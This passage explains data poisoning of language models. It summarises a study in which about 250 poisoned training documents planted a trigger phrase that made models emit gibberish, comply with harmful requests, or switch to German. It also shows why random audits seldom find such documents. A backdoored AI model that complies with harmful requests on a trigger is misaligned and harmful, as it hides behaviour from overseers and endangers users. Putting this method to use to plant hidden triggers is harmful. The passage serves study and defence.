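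Deliberate poisoning can also have effects that a bound in ε does not describe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added training documents in which random text followed the phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

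For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When estimating a Gaussian mean, that level of contamination would add an error of about two millionths of a standard deviation. The models still behaved normally without the trigger, so an average over ordinary prompts would also show almost no error. But if clean documents never contain the trigger phrase, every document that contains it is bad, however large the rest of the collection is. The rare feature in regression poses the same difficulty.

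Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. They did not test preference labels, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number 250 may not carry over to other kinds of training or to larger models.

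A random audit is unlikely to catch so few documents. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are bad, an audit of 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Even if the audit finds no bad documents, the collection could still contain as many as about 30,000.
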